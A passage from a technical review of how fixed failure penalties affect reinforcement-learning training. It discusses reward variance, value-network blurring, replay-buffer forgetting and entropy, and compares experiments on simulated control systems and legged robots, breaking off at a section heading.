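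For example, suppose q is 1 in 1,000 and p is 1,000. The penalty then averages 1 point per attempt, with a standard deviation of about 32 points. A batch of 100 attempts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no accident, in which case the policy seems to carry no risk. If the batch contains one accident, the average penalty appears to be 10 points per attempt, ten times its true value. The algorithm would need about 100,000 attempts to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1 points, compared with 100 if there were no accidents.

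Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted an accident probability of around one in a billion, which would require a penalty far above a billion. An algorithm would also need a billion attempts, on average, to encounter one accident. The usual way to reduce noise is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, but they argued that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They concluded that hard constraints outside the learned part of the system should enforce safety.

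### One fall can dominate the value network

Algorithms that learn a value function avoid some of this noise, but with a large penalty, one unexpected fall can dominate their updates. They train a network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the returns it should have predicted. Suppose a batch of 256 steps contains 255 with errors of about 1 point and one unexpected fall with an error of 1,000. The fall makes up 99.97 per cent of the squared error and, because each correction is proportional to its error, about 80 per cent of the total correction. All states share the network's parameters, so this correction also changes the estimates for states that have nothing to do with falling.

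*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer et al., 2022) reports that rare failures destabilised training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The experiment used a version of soft actor-critic that learns a separate value for each part of the reward. Falling carried no explicit penalty, but it ended the attempt and so forfeited all later reward. Ant seldom falls even before training, so the data contained few falls, and these produced very large errors. Letting attempts continue after a fall reduced the errors and improved performance. Ordinary soft actor-critic was less affected, possibly because gains and losses partly cancel when a network predicts only their total.

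Large reward values can disrupt learning even when they occur often. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) added 100 to every reward in tasks that never end. This does not change which policy is best, but almost every combination of task and algorithm failed badly. Lengthening the horizon by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, which is one way to keep a delayed penalty effective, also hurt performance. In a driving simulator, *Automated vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (2018) found that an agent learned almost nothing after its rewards were multiplied by 100. The paper attributes this to oversized updates, which can leave parts of a network permanently inactive.

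### The network blurs the boundary

A sufficient penalty creates a sharp drop in value at the edge of the viability kernel. A neural network tends to give similar states similar values, so it turns the drop into a slope.

Suppose a robot can always recover from a lean of less than 20 degrees and never from a larger one. The true value is 100 below 20 degrees and −400 above it, but the network's estimate falls evenly from 100 to −400 between 15 and 25 degrees. At 16 degrees, the estimate is 50, half the true value. If a larger penalty increases the drop to 5,000 points, the estimate at 16 degrees falls to −400, even though the robot can still recover. Just past 20 degrees, the estimates are too high.

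The slope can also outweigh differences in task reward. With a drop of 500 points over 10 degrees, leaning a tenth of a degree further lowers the network's estimate by 5 points. If a faster gait earns 4 points more but leans that much further, the network will rank it below the slower one, even though both are safe.

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in a small grid world. An agent had to cross an island to reach a goal, and stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action, and it received an image of the whole grid as input. After some early penalties, it gave uniformly low values to all states, including safe ones. It then moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out.

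The researchers then gave the network one extra input, the distance to the nearest water. With it, the agent learned low values for squares beside the water and high values for squares further away, explored more of the island, and found the best policy. Both agents had the same task and penalty, so the first agent's failure came from the learning process, not from the penalised problem.

Designers can rarely supply such a distance, so Mani and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the number of steps to failure from the agent's own experience. They added it to several constrained learning methods. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, adding it to one of these methods reduced drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176. The second network only predicts failures within a limited number of steps, so a state counts as safe if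 failure is certain but further away.

### Why agents settle on standing still

Early in training, almost every attempt to walk ends in a fall. In *Bipedal Walker*, an agent that covers 2 per cent of the course earns about 6 points and then loses 100 for falling, so it scores about −94. Standing still scores about 0. So far, then, the agent has done better by standing still, and the more it stands still, the less it learns about walking. If the penalty for falling were 1 point, the same attempt would score about 5, which is more than standing still and would encourage further attempts.

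MacGlashan and colleagues tested nearly this change on a harder version of the course with more obstacles. They measured how strongly each part of the reward influenced the agent's actions, and found that the fall penalty dominated early in training. They then started the penalty at 1 per cent of its normal weight and gradually raised it to 100 per cent. Over the first 200,000 updates, these agents made significantly more forward progress than agents with a constant penalty. The researchers did not report the number of falls. Their method eventually produced good policies even with a constant penalty, so the penalty mainly slowed learning here.

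In other tasks the effect was more severe. *Trajectory First* (2025) greatly increased the collision penalty in a simulated task where a robot presses a button. An existing method produced policies that never touched the button and earned returns near zero. A second method first searched for promising trajectories and started training from those, and all of its policies solved the task under the same penalty. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that a legged robot trained from scratch tends to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling. Its designers added a bonus for moving at close to the commanded speed.

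An agent can learn successfully and still end up standing still if doing nothing is an optimal policy. That was the case when *RLVP* (2026) trained agents with a penalty and no reward for success, and every run ended with a success rate of zero. It was also the case for the robot in the windy yard once its penalty was large enough.

### Forgetting what failure costs

An agent that learns to avoid failure also stops collecting examples of it. Many algorithms train on a *replay buffer*, a store of recent experience that discards the oldest steps when full. A buffer of a million steps holds 1,000 attempts of 1,000 steps each. If the robot falls once in every 2,000 attempts on average, the buffer contains no falls about 61 per cent of the time. The size of p then makes no difference, because no step in the training data includes the penalty. The network keeps changing as it learns other things,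 and its estimates for dangerous states can drift upwards until the agent tries them again.

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) gave an early account of this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They argued that a large negative reward cannot solve it, because the penalty stops having an effect once the failures have left the replay buffer. An agent that stores its values in a table does not have this problem, since updating one entry does not change the others.

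They demonstrated this with a game called *Adventure Seeker*. A player on a hill moves left or right in small, noisy steps and earns more reward the higher it stands, but falls off if it goes too far. Going left above a certain height and right below it solves the game. A DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right, over the edge. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate. Falling ended the attempt in both games but carried no additional penalty, so these experiments did not directly test their claim about large negative rewards.

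One proposed remedy, *intrinsic fear*, trains a second network to predict whether a failure will follow within a set number of steps. This network learns from a permanent store of dangerous states, and the agent receives a penalty in proportion to the predicted danger. On *Adventure Seeker*, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts.

On Cart-Pole, the results depended on how early the warning came. With a short warning period, some runs lasted for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the failing runs, the second network signalled danger only in the last five steps, when the pole could no longer be saved, so the researchers used a warning period of 20 steps. Replaying old failures to the DQN more often did not help, so lost data may be only part of the explanation. The agent may also need a warning before it reaches an unviable state.

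Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than the plain DQN in all three Atari games tested. They also lost fewer lives in *Asteroids*, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives at about the same rate as the DQN.

Later experiments support parts of this account. MacGlashan and colleagues trained an agent to land a simulated spacecraft and tracked its estimate of the crash penalty. The true value can never be above zero, but once the agent had learned to land, the estimate drifted around zero and was sometimes positive. The drift was worst with a small replay buffer of 20,000 steps. Keeping the estimate at or below zero made it easier to interpret but did not change how well the agent landed.

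*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) describes another reason why agents underestimate danger. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost tends to pick one whose cost the network has underestimated. The researchers compared the predicted costs of two constrained learning methods with the actual average costs over 1,000 attempts, and the predictions were consistently too low during training. Their own method keeps a memory of unsafe states and raises the cost estimates near them, which significantly reduced violations.

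They also tried replacing this memory with a constant added to the cost. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This is only indirect evidence about failure penalties, because the underlying methods enforce a separate cost limit, but it shows that a larger added cost can make a trained agent less safe.

### When the algorithm also rewards randomness

Entropy regularisation, the bonus for random actions, creates a further difficulty. As *Viability of Future Actions* proves, it always leaves some chance of an unsafe action, even when the penalty is large enough to make the most probable action safe. The size of that chance depends on the temperature α, because the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(q/α), where q is the action's value, including future bonuses. If an unsafe action is worth Δ less than a safe one,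 its probability relative to the safe action is

exp(−Δ/α)

A gap of 6.9 points makes the unsafe action a thousandth as likely as the safe one at a temperature of 1, but half as likely at a temperature of 10.

Massiani and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a three-square cliff in the middle of the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses a point per step until it reaches the right-hand column. They calculated the optimal policies exactly, so approximation errors did not affect the results. At higher temperatures, the most probable path was longer and stayed further from the cliff. But for any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature made the policy unsafe. In this grid, an agent that goes over the cliff stops losing points and keeps collecting the bonus for randomness, so the penalty has to outweigh both benefits.

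When the penalty is large enough, randomness in training can make the final policy more robust. The researchers trained the pendulum without noise, using a penalty of 90, and then disturbed its motor. With disturbances of up to half the motor's maximum strength, policies trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16 per cent of attempts, while those trained at 0.5 avoided it in nearly all.

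The one-legged Hopper showed a similar pattern. With disturbances of up to half its maximum motor command, its success rate rose from 31 per cent at a temperature of 0.1 to 92 per cent at 0.8. The gait slowed as the temperature rose. At high temperatures, the robot learned to hop in some runs and to stand still in others with the same settings, so at least some runs had not found the optimal policy. The penalty was the same throughout (500 in the paper's text, but 300 in its list of settings), so a larger penalty did not make the robot stand still.

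### Rescaling, clipping and phasing in the penalty

The simplest response is to divide all rewards by a constant. This prevents very large values, but a penalty 1,000 times the task reward remains 1,000 times as large, and the task reward may become too small to learn from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) found that rescaling can have a large effect, but the results were inconsistent across tasks. In one example, the agent failed to learn when the scale was below 0.01.

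Clipping limits each reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which can make training more stable. But it also turns a penalty of 1,000 into a penalty of 1, which may be below the threshold p* needed for the safety guarantee. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) varied the size of the penalties for an agent that defends a computer network. The researchers capped penalties at 100 because they feared that larger ones would slow training, and they found that very small ones did slow it.

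Engineers can also clip the value estimates instead of changing the rewards. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), some agents developed very large value estimates and could not beat the game's built-in opponents. Clipping the estimates did not help, so the researchers reduced the negative rewards. A designer who needs a penalty above p* cannot reduce it below that threshold.

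Raising the penalty gradually still brings it to the same final weight, and the walker experiment is the clearest evidence that this helps. Lipton and colleagues phased in their fear penalty in every experiment because training with large penalties was more stable that way, and *GeCCo* (2025) starts some of its penalties for a legged robot at zero. But while the weight is below the threshold, the agent can gain from unsafe behaviour such as the lunge, and it may have to unlearn it later.

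MacGlashan and colleagues also tried an existing technique that changes how the network learns. When parts of the reward produced conflicting updates to the network, the technique reduced the influence of the parts with very large errors. This largely solved the problem with rare falls on Ant, but in a speed test on the harder walker course it slowed training from 142 updates per second to 26.

None of these papers proves that a fixed penalty keeps an agent safe when a neural network approximates its values. The theorems in *Safe Value Functions* and *Viability of Future Actions* describe exact optimal policies. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose when its danger predictor is imperfect, but not on how often the agent fails. Gao and colleagues prove that their cost estimates converge to the correct values, but only for a finite problem with the values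 stored in a table. Their proof also requires the agent to try every action in every state, including unsafe states, infinitely often.

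## The same penalty weights on simple and complex simulated systems

There is no proof for neural networks, so the evidence has to come from experiments. *Solving Stabilize-Avoid Optimal Control via Epigraph Form and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the most direct comparison. In it, So and Fan trained one algorithm with the same three penalty weights on four simulated systems, ranging from a point on a line to a fighter jet.

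### Three weights on four systems

In each task, the agent has to steer the system into a goal region and keep it there without breaking any limits. It minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward, and at every step it pays

l + p · max(0, h)

where l is zero in the goal region and grows with distance from it, and h is positive only in the failure set and grows with the size of the violation. This is a graded penalty, and the run continues after a violation. So and Fan set p to 0, 1 and 10. They trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

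The four systems were:

- **Double integrator.** A point moves along a line, and the agent sets its acceleration. It has to stop between positions 0.65 and 0.85 while keeping both its position and its speed between −1 and 1.
- **Single integrator.** A point moves inside a circle towards a small goal at the centre, avoiding a wedge-shaped obstacle.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to bring its torso to a strip 0.2 units wide and stay there. Its torso must not drop below a height of 0.7 or tilt more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). From some starting positions it has to hop backwards.
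- **F16.** A jet has to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet while flying along a corridor 400 feet wide and 1,000 feet high.

The safety rate is the share of test runs with no violation. The stabilisation rate is the share that reach the goal region and stay there for the last 50 steps. The table gives both as percentages, with safety first. It also includes CPPO, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and So and Fan's own method, EFPPO, which gives the agent an upper limit on task cost instead of penalising violations.

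| System | State variables | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 10 | CPPO | EFPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 55 / 100 | 61 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Single integrator | 2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Hopper | 12 | 0 / 89.3 | 67.6 / 66.1 | 3.7 / 8.7 | 72.4 / 8.7 | 83.3 / 84.3 |
| F16 | 17 | 0 / 91.7 | 65.7 / 74.2 | 0 / 9.2 | 82.7 / 1.2 | 82.3 / 84.3 |

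On the double integrator, the fixed penalty behaves as the theory predicts. Breaking a limit can save time, because the fastest trip from the far end of the line reaches a speed of about 1.3, above the limit of 1. A penalty weight of 1 prevents few violations, but raising it to 10 prevents them all. At that weight, the controller's task cost is only 1 per cent higher than EFPPO's.

On the hopper and the F16, most runs are safe with a penalty weight of 1, but almost none are safe with a weight of 10, which also ruins performance on the task.

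### Evidence that training failed

So and Fan only suspect that larger costs destabilised training on the hopper, but their figures support a firmer conclusion. The hopper controller trained with p = 1 completed 67.6 per cent of its runs without a violation, at an average cost of 3.0. A run without a violation incurs no penalty at any weight, so this controller's average cost on those runs would also be 3.0 with p = 10. The best possible controller for p = 10 must do at least as well from the same starting states.

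The controller trained with p = 10 had an average cost of 15.5 over all runs. If it matched the controller trained with p = 1 on those 67.6 per cent, its cost on the remaining runs would have to average more than 41, compared with 5.5 for the p = 1 controller. The same calculation for the F16 gives more than 10, compared with 1.8. In both cases, PPO almost certainly missed a much better solution to the problem it was solving. The results at p = 10 are therefore evidence of a training failure and do not show that the weight itself was unsuitable.

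The single integrator, which has only two state variables, has a milder version of the same problem. Heading straight for the centre is optimal from every starting point and never touches the obstacle, so the penalty should make no difference at any weight. With p = 10, the trained controller was still safe, but its cost was 26 per cent higher than with p = 0. So and Fan attribute the increase to the value network having to represent both very large costs inside the obstacle and very small ones near the goal.

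The violations that remain at p = 1 are harder to explain. On the two simple systems, So and Fan could calculate the viability kernel and started every test run inside it. On the hopper and the F16 they could not, so they drew starting states from a rough box, and violations may have been unavoidable from some of those states. Such states cannot account for all the violations. EFPPO was safe in 83.3 per cent of hopper runs, and a version of it with a fixed budget was safe in 85.6 per cent of F16 runs, so at least 16 and 20 per cent of runs, respectively, were avoidable failures at p = 1. The weight may have been too small, or training may have been inadequate here too.

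So and Fan also write that the best hopper policy with no penalty should already be safe. If so, the complete lack of safe runs at p = 0 would be another training failure. But the task cost depends only on the robot's horizontal position, so a hopper lying on its side in the goal region incurs no task cost. The controller trained without a penalty had the lowest average cost, which suggests that falling may have been a good way to reach the goal region.

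### Other differences between the systems

The experiment does not isolate the effect of complexity, because the same weight sets a different balance between safety and the goal on each system. On the hopper with p = 1, having the torso 0.1 units too low counts as much per step as being 0.1 units outside the goal region. On the F16, So and Fan divide the altitude error by 250 and the distance outside the corridor's side walls by 50. Being a foot beyond a wall therefore counts five times as much as a foot of altitude error at p = 1, and fifty times as much at p = 10.

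Violations also last longer in some systems than in others. In the double integrator, a point that exceeds its speed limit can slow down within a few steps. The F16 simulation freezes the jet's state if it leaves the range in which the aerodynamic data are valid, so a single mistake could add a penalty at every remaining step. A weight of 10 may therefore produce far larger total penalties on the F16 than on the double integrator, regardless of the number of state variables.

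The safety rate also measures something slightly different from what the penalty discourages. A hopper that tilts to 0.201 radians for one step counts as unsafe, but at p = 10 its penalty is only 0.01. Some unsafe runs may have exceeded the limit only slightly, although the poor stabilisation rates show that the controllers had more serious problems.

Three weights are also too few to establish that fixed penalties fail on the complex systems, since a weight of 3 might have worked well on both. Because So and Fan report a single figure for each setting, without the variation between training runs, it is unclear how reliably a weight of 10 fails.

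### How much the alternatives gained

The paper claims a ten-fold improvement in stabilisation over methods such as CPPO. Compared with the better fixed weight, EFPPO raised the stabilisation rate from 66 to 84 per cent on the hopper and from 74 to 84 per cent on the F16.

That gain still matters because a useful controller has to be safe and stable in the same run. On the hopper, the published rates imply that 34 to 66 per cent of runs were both safe and stable at p = 1, compared with 68 to 83 per cent for EFPPO. On the F16, the ranges are 40 to 66 per cent at p = 1 and 67 to 82 per cent for EFPPO. EFPPO was therefore better on both systems, even under the assumptions most favourable to the fixed penalty.

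CPPO kept the complex systems fairly safe but almost never stabilised them. In So and Fan's experiments, its limit on violations was zero. If violations are unavoidable from some starting states, no policy can meet that limit, and the multiplier, CPPO's adjustable penalty weight, keeps rising until training becomes unstable or the multiplier reaches its cap. An adjustable weight can therefore also become too large. However, CPPO's safety rates suggest that a high weight reached gradually need not make a controller as unsafe as a fixed weight of 10 did.

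### When one weight covers both danger and effort

Two later studies use harder tasks, in which the agent must reach a goal, avoid unsafe regions and use as little energy or effort as possible. So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, compared their method, RC-PPO, with several others, including agents trained on the fixed weighted sum

r − β · (20 · 1_F + c)

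where r rewards reaching the goal and c is the effort at each step. They tried β = 0.1 and β = 10. Raising β increases the failure penalty from 2 points to 200, but it also makes effort 100 times as expensive. The comparison therefore cannot show what a larger failure penalty would do by itself.

When the only reward was 20 points for reaching the goal, all the methods compared with RC-PPO had very low success rates. When So and colleagues added potential-based shaping to those methods, the success rates of the best ones rose to about RC-PPO's level. RC-PPO still reached the goal with up to 57 per cent less cumulative cost than existing methods.

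One test used a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly. With β = 0.1, PPO always reached the upright position, at a cost of 97.7. With β = 10, it succeeded in only 31 per cent of runs. RC-PPO always succeeded, at a cost of 35.3, by swinging the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. Strong random noise in the motor commands reduced this advantage, with costs of 150.2 for PPO and 132.9 for RC-PPO.

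The pendulum had no unsafe region, so this result concerns only the balance between effort and success. Discounting may explain part of the difference. RC-PPO's saving of 62.4 units of effort is worth about 6.2 points at β = 0.1. With γ = 0.99, arriving 37 steps later reduces a 20-point goal reward by the same amount. The weighted sum therefore rewards faster arrival even when a slower route uses much less energy.

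So and colleagues also searched over five goal rewards, five penalties for each step spent outside the goal and three effort weights. RC-PPO achieved a better balance of success and cost than any PPO policy from the search. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of two weights, but the search did not include a failure penalty.

### An example in which no weight works

To show that poor tuning does not fully explain the problem, So and colleagues give an example with two equally likely starting states, A and B. From A, the agent can reach one goal at a cost of 10 or another at a cost of 20. From B, it can reach a goal at a cost of 30 or give up at no cost. The designer wants the agent to reach a goal from both states at the lowest possible cost, so it should choose the goal with a cost of 10 from A and the goal with a cost of 30 from B.

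The rewards are 10 for the lower-cost goal from A, 20 for the higher-cost goal from A, and 20 for the goal from B. With a weight w on cost, the agent chooses the lower-cost goal from A only when w is above 1. It goes to the goal from B only when w is below 2/3, so no value of w produces both choices.

The conflict arises because the expensive goal has a higher reward, although the designer does not care which goal the agent reaches from A. If all three goals gave a reward of 20, any w between 0 and 2/3 would produce the right behaviour. So and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable reward exists but say that constructing one generally requires knowing the optimal policy. In this example, equal rewards would have been enough. The example therefore shows that a weight cannot repair a badly chosen reward, but it does not show that every weighted sum must fail.

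### The same comparison with random outcomes

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended these tasks to systems with random outcomes. Its method, RAPCPO, minimises cost while aiming for a required probability of success, set to 50 per cent. The paper compared RAPCPO with several methods, including PPO with the weighted sum above and β = 0.1. The hopper and the two-legged HalfCheetah had 10 per cent random noise in their actions, and the other two tasks were deterministic.

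The table shows average costs over all runs. The success rates for the fixed weight follow from the average costs that Pan and colleagues give for successful runs, failed runs and all runs.

| Task | Cost, fixed weight | Cost, RAPCPO | Success, fixed weight | Success, RAPCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 236 | 62 | 72% | 78% |
| FixedWing | 203 | 37 | 82% | 88% |
| Safety Hopper | 107 | 43 | 85% | 94% |
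| Safety HalfCheetah | 122 | 43 | 75% | 80% |

The policies differed much more in effort than in success. Those trained with the fixed weight usually reached the goal safely but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as much effort. Some of this excess is expected, because effort counts for little in the reward when β = 0.1. Pan and colleagues did not test any other weight.

The fixed weight outperformed RC-PPO on PointGoal and FixedWing when RC-PPO had the same amount of training as RAPCPO. RC-PPO succeeded in 62 per cent of runs on PointGoal and 74 per cent on FixedWing, about 10 and 8 percentage points below the fixed weight. Pan and colleagues doubled RC-PPO's training for the main comparison.

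The older methods performed significantly worse when Pan and colleagues lengthened the horizon by raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, even though this should reduce the effect of delay.

RAPCPO's users must still choose the required probability of success. On the hopper, values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. At zero, the robot barely moved, and from 0.8 upwards, the cost rose sharply with little gain in success.

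### The penalties in Safety Gym were adaptive

In the experiments accompanying OpenAI's Safety Gym, released in November 2019, methods that adjusted a penalty on unsafe behaviour during training kept much closer to the cost limit than a more elaborate constrained method. These results therefore don't show that fixed penalties work.

The benchmark's 18 environments with safety requirements combine three robots (a sliding point, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot), three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two obstacle densities. Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, with no information about safety costs. They then trained versions of both with a Lagrange multiplier, along with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which recalculates its penalty coefficient at every update.

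Each method's scores are relative to ordinary PPO and averaged over all 18 environments, with three runs in each. TRPO with a multiplier earned 33 per cent of PPO's return, and its cost above the limit was 1.8 per cent of PPO's. PPO with a multiplier earned 24 per cent of ordinary PPO's return and had 2.6 per cent of its excess cost. CPO earned 78 per cent of PPO's return, but its excess cost was 59 per cent of PPO's.

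These results favour adjustable penalties over CPO for meeting a limit, though with much lower return. The only fixed weight in the experiment was zero, so the results do not show whether a well-chosen fixed penalty would have done better or worse. The range of robots and obstacle densities would have suited a test of how the best weight changes with difficulty.

The same confusion can arise with newer benchmarks. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which covers planning problems in operations research, includes a method called penalty-based PPO. Its penalty also rises when costs exceed their budget and falls when they do not.

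### Sweeps over more weights

A wider set of tests does not show that complex systems tolerate only small weights. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments. The researchers recorded the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. They also selected the weight with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return.

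| Environment | Largest weight that kept 75% of return | Selected weight |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom, a small grid world | 1 | 0.3 |
| CarGoal | 10 | 0.3 (no weight met the rule) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 |

The grid world tolerated the smallest weight, and the four-legged Ant tied for the largest. If complexity alone set the limit, the order would be roughly reversed. The scale of the rewards and costs in each environment probably matters at least as much. In CarGoal, every weight tested clearly reduced the return, so the designer could not use any of them to improve safety without that loss.

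The researchers ran this sweep on models they had already trained, so it is weak evidence about whether a large weight would disrupt training from scratch. It does show how poorly a weight transfers between systems. The weight selected for Ant was 33 times the one selected for HalfCheetah, and ten times the largest that worked in the grid world.

Large weights can also work well when the agent does not have to explore. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns from a fixed set of recorded data and adjusts its penalty weight up to a cap. In a task where a drone flies in circles, a cap of 2 left the average cost at more than 13 times the permitted level. With a cap of 5, the cost fell to 0.23 times that level, and with a cap of 10 it fell to zero. On a similar task with Ant, where costs were already low, larger caps could reduce the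 reward. Although a cap is not a fixed weight, the drone results show that penalizing violations more heavily does not always make learning fail. The recorded data already contain examples of movement, so a harsh penalty cannot stop the agent from collecting them.

An agent that learns by trial and error can get a similar head start. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with indicator penalties of 1 and 1,000. For a four-rotor drone, the researchers started the penalised agent from a policy that could already follow a flight path, to avoid poor early exploration. This makes the comparison fairer to the fixed penalty, but it also means the agent doesn't have to learn to fly while facing a penalty of 1,000 for each violation.

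## Evidence from legged robots

Legged robots have most of the properties that make a penalty weight hard to choose. Engineers still routinely train them with fixed penalties, and many of these robots walk well. Published experiments mostly vary the penalties for tilt, energy use or slipping feet, and few vary the penalty for falling.

### Why walking is difficult for a fixed weight

A legged robot can push against the ground only while a foot is on it. If the robot starts to tip while a leg is in the air, that leg cannot help until its foot lands, and the landing abruptly changes the robot's speed. A foot that lands slightly too early or too far to one side can therefore make a fall certain well before the body reaches the ground. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that a single misstep on rough terrain can end an attempt.

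Their settings also show how much the delay can matter. They trained seven simulated robots with two algorithms, using the same reward functions for both and a control step of 0.02 seconds. The discount factor was 0.99 for PPO and 0.97 for their version of soft actor-critic. If a fall becomes certain one second before it happens, the penalty arrives 50 steps late. A penalty of 200 points is then discounted to 121 points under PPO and 44 under soft actor-critic. Switching from PPO to soft actor-critic with these discount factors therefore cuts the effective penalty by almost two thirds, even though the reward function stays the same.

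Having many reward terms makes the weights harder to tune. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) list earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and write that tuning the weights often takes several months. The weights also interact, so a change that reduces slipping may slow the robot or alter its gait.

### What a current reward function contains

Xing, Ree and Plancher (2026), in *MPC-Injection*, publish a complete reward function for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot. They adapted it from the manufacturer's training code and retuned the weights. Eight of its terms add points and 13 subtract them. These are some of them:

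| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Forward progress | 6.0 |
| Matching the commanded velocity | 4.0 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 2.5 |
| Termination of the attempt | −10 |
| Forward or backward tilt, squared | −2.0 |
| Exceeding a joint's soft limit | −1.0 |
| Slipping feet | −0.12 |
| Change in action between steps, squared | −0.045 |
| Joint acceleration, squared | −0.0000003 |

Each weight multiplies a different quantity, so the weights are not directly comparable. Joint acceleration has the smallest weight, but if all 12 joints accelerate at 200 radians per second squared, that term subtracts 0.14 points per step, about as much as a 15-degree tilt does.

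The termination penalty has the largest weight but supplies only a small part of the deterrent against falling. A robot that follows its commands perfectly receives 6.5 points per step from the two matching terms. At γ = 0.99, the paper's setting for this robot, those rewards total 650 points after discounting, and a robot that falls loses all of them. The termination penalty adds less than 2 per cent to that loss. It matters more early in training, when the robot receives little reward and so has little to lose by falling.

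Sabatini and colleagues give two humanoids, the Unitree H1 and G1, a termination penalty of 200 points. The H1 can earn at most 2 points per step for following commands, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty is about as large as the discounted future reward it loses by falling. Their reward functions for five four-legged robots have no termination penalty, and both algorithms still learned to follow commands over rough simulated terrain.

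Fixed weights can also produce a controller that works on a real robot. Xing and colleagues trained one on the 21-term reward, and it walked stably on a physical Go2, though with rather hard foot strikes. When rewarded for speed alone, a simulated Go2 learned to move by vibrating its legs. Termination penalties of 0, 10 and 200 are each workable in some reward function, but neither paper varied the penalty, so it is unclear how much difference it makes.

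### Two kinds of penalty

A termination penalty applies only when the robot falls, but penalties for torque, energy and joint acceleration apply at every step, even during safe walking. The existence proof in *Safe Value Functions* covers only penalties for failure. Every gait uses some energy, so raising the weight on the energy penalty without limit favours standing still.

An energy weight therefore balances two things the designer wants, much as a penalty weight does when the designer tolerates some risk. If no energy weight gives a good gait, that does not contradict the proof.

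Penalising a robot for tilting can act as an early penalty for falling, but ordinary walking also involves some tilt, so penalising every degree can mean that a slower, stiffer gait earns the most reward.

### A fixed penalty that kept a robot level

The clearest success for a fixed weight comes from a paper that argues for adjustable ones. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, simulated a Unitree B1, a four-legged robot weighing 60 kilograms. Its reward was

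R = λ₀ · speed − λ₁ · |roll| − λ₂ · |pitch|

where roll is sideways tilt, pitch is forward or backward tilt, and the λs are the weights, which the paper calls gains. A tilt above 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, counted as a violation. The researchers chose each method's settings by grid search, then trained the robot for 500 short attempts per run, with more than ten runs per method.

| Method | Tilt during training | Violations during training | Final speed |
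|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | Above 30° | Estimated probability 0.85 | 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed barrier penalties | Mostly below 20° | Estimated probability 0.16 to 0.60 | not compared |
| Lagrange multiplier | About 20° | Estimated probability 0.02 | not compared |
| Fixed penalty | Below 10° | 3 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | Within the limit | 0 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
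| ROGER, the paper's method | Within the limit, with one exception | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

(CRPO ignores the task reward and reduces only the penalty whenever a violation exceeds a set tolerance.)

The first and fourth rows show the effect of the fixed penalty, because the robot and the learning method were the same. With no penalty, the robot tilted beyond the limit most of the time. With a well-chosen penalty, it almost never did, even while still learning. The fixed penalty also led to fewer violations than the Lagrange multiplier, which needs several updates to rise from near zero to a useful value.

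The paper also fits a smooth curve to the recorded angles and uses it to estimate a violation probability of 2 × 10⁻¹² for the fixed penalty. But three violations occurred in 25,000 steps, or about 1 in 8,300, so the count is a better guide than the estimate.

The barrier penalties also had fixed weights, but they penalized the robot heavily only near the limit. One possible reason for their poor results is that a tilting robot has momentum, so a penalty that starts near the limit comes too late. The plain penalty applied as soon as the robot began to tilt.

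The task was relatively gentle. The controller produced a rhythmic stepping pattern for eight joints, and the joints that swing the legs sideways stayed locked. Training started from a standing posture, and exploration changed the gait between attempts instead of adding noise at every time step. The experiment also measured tilt, so it does not show how large a penalty for falling needs to be.

### What adjusting the weights added

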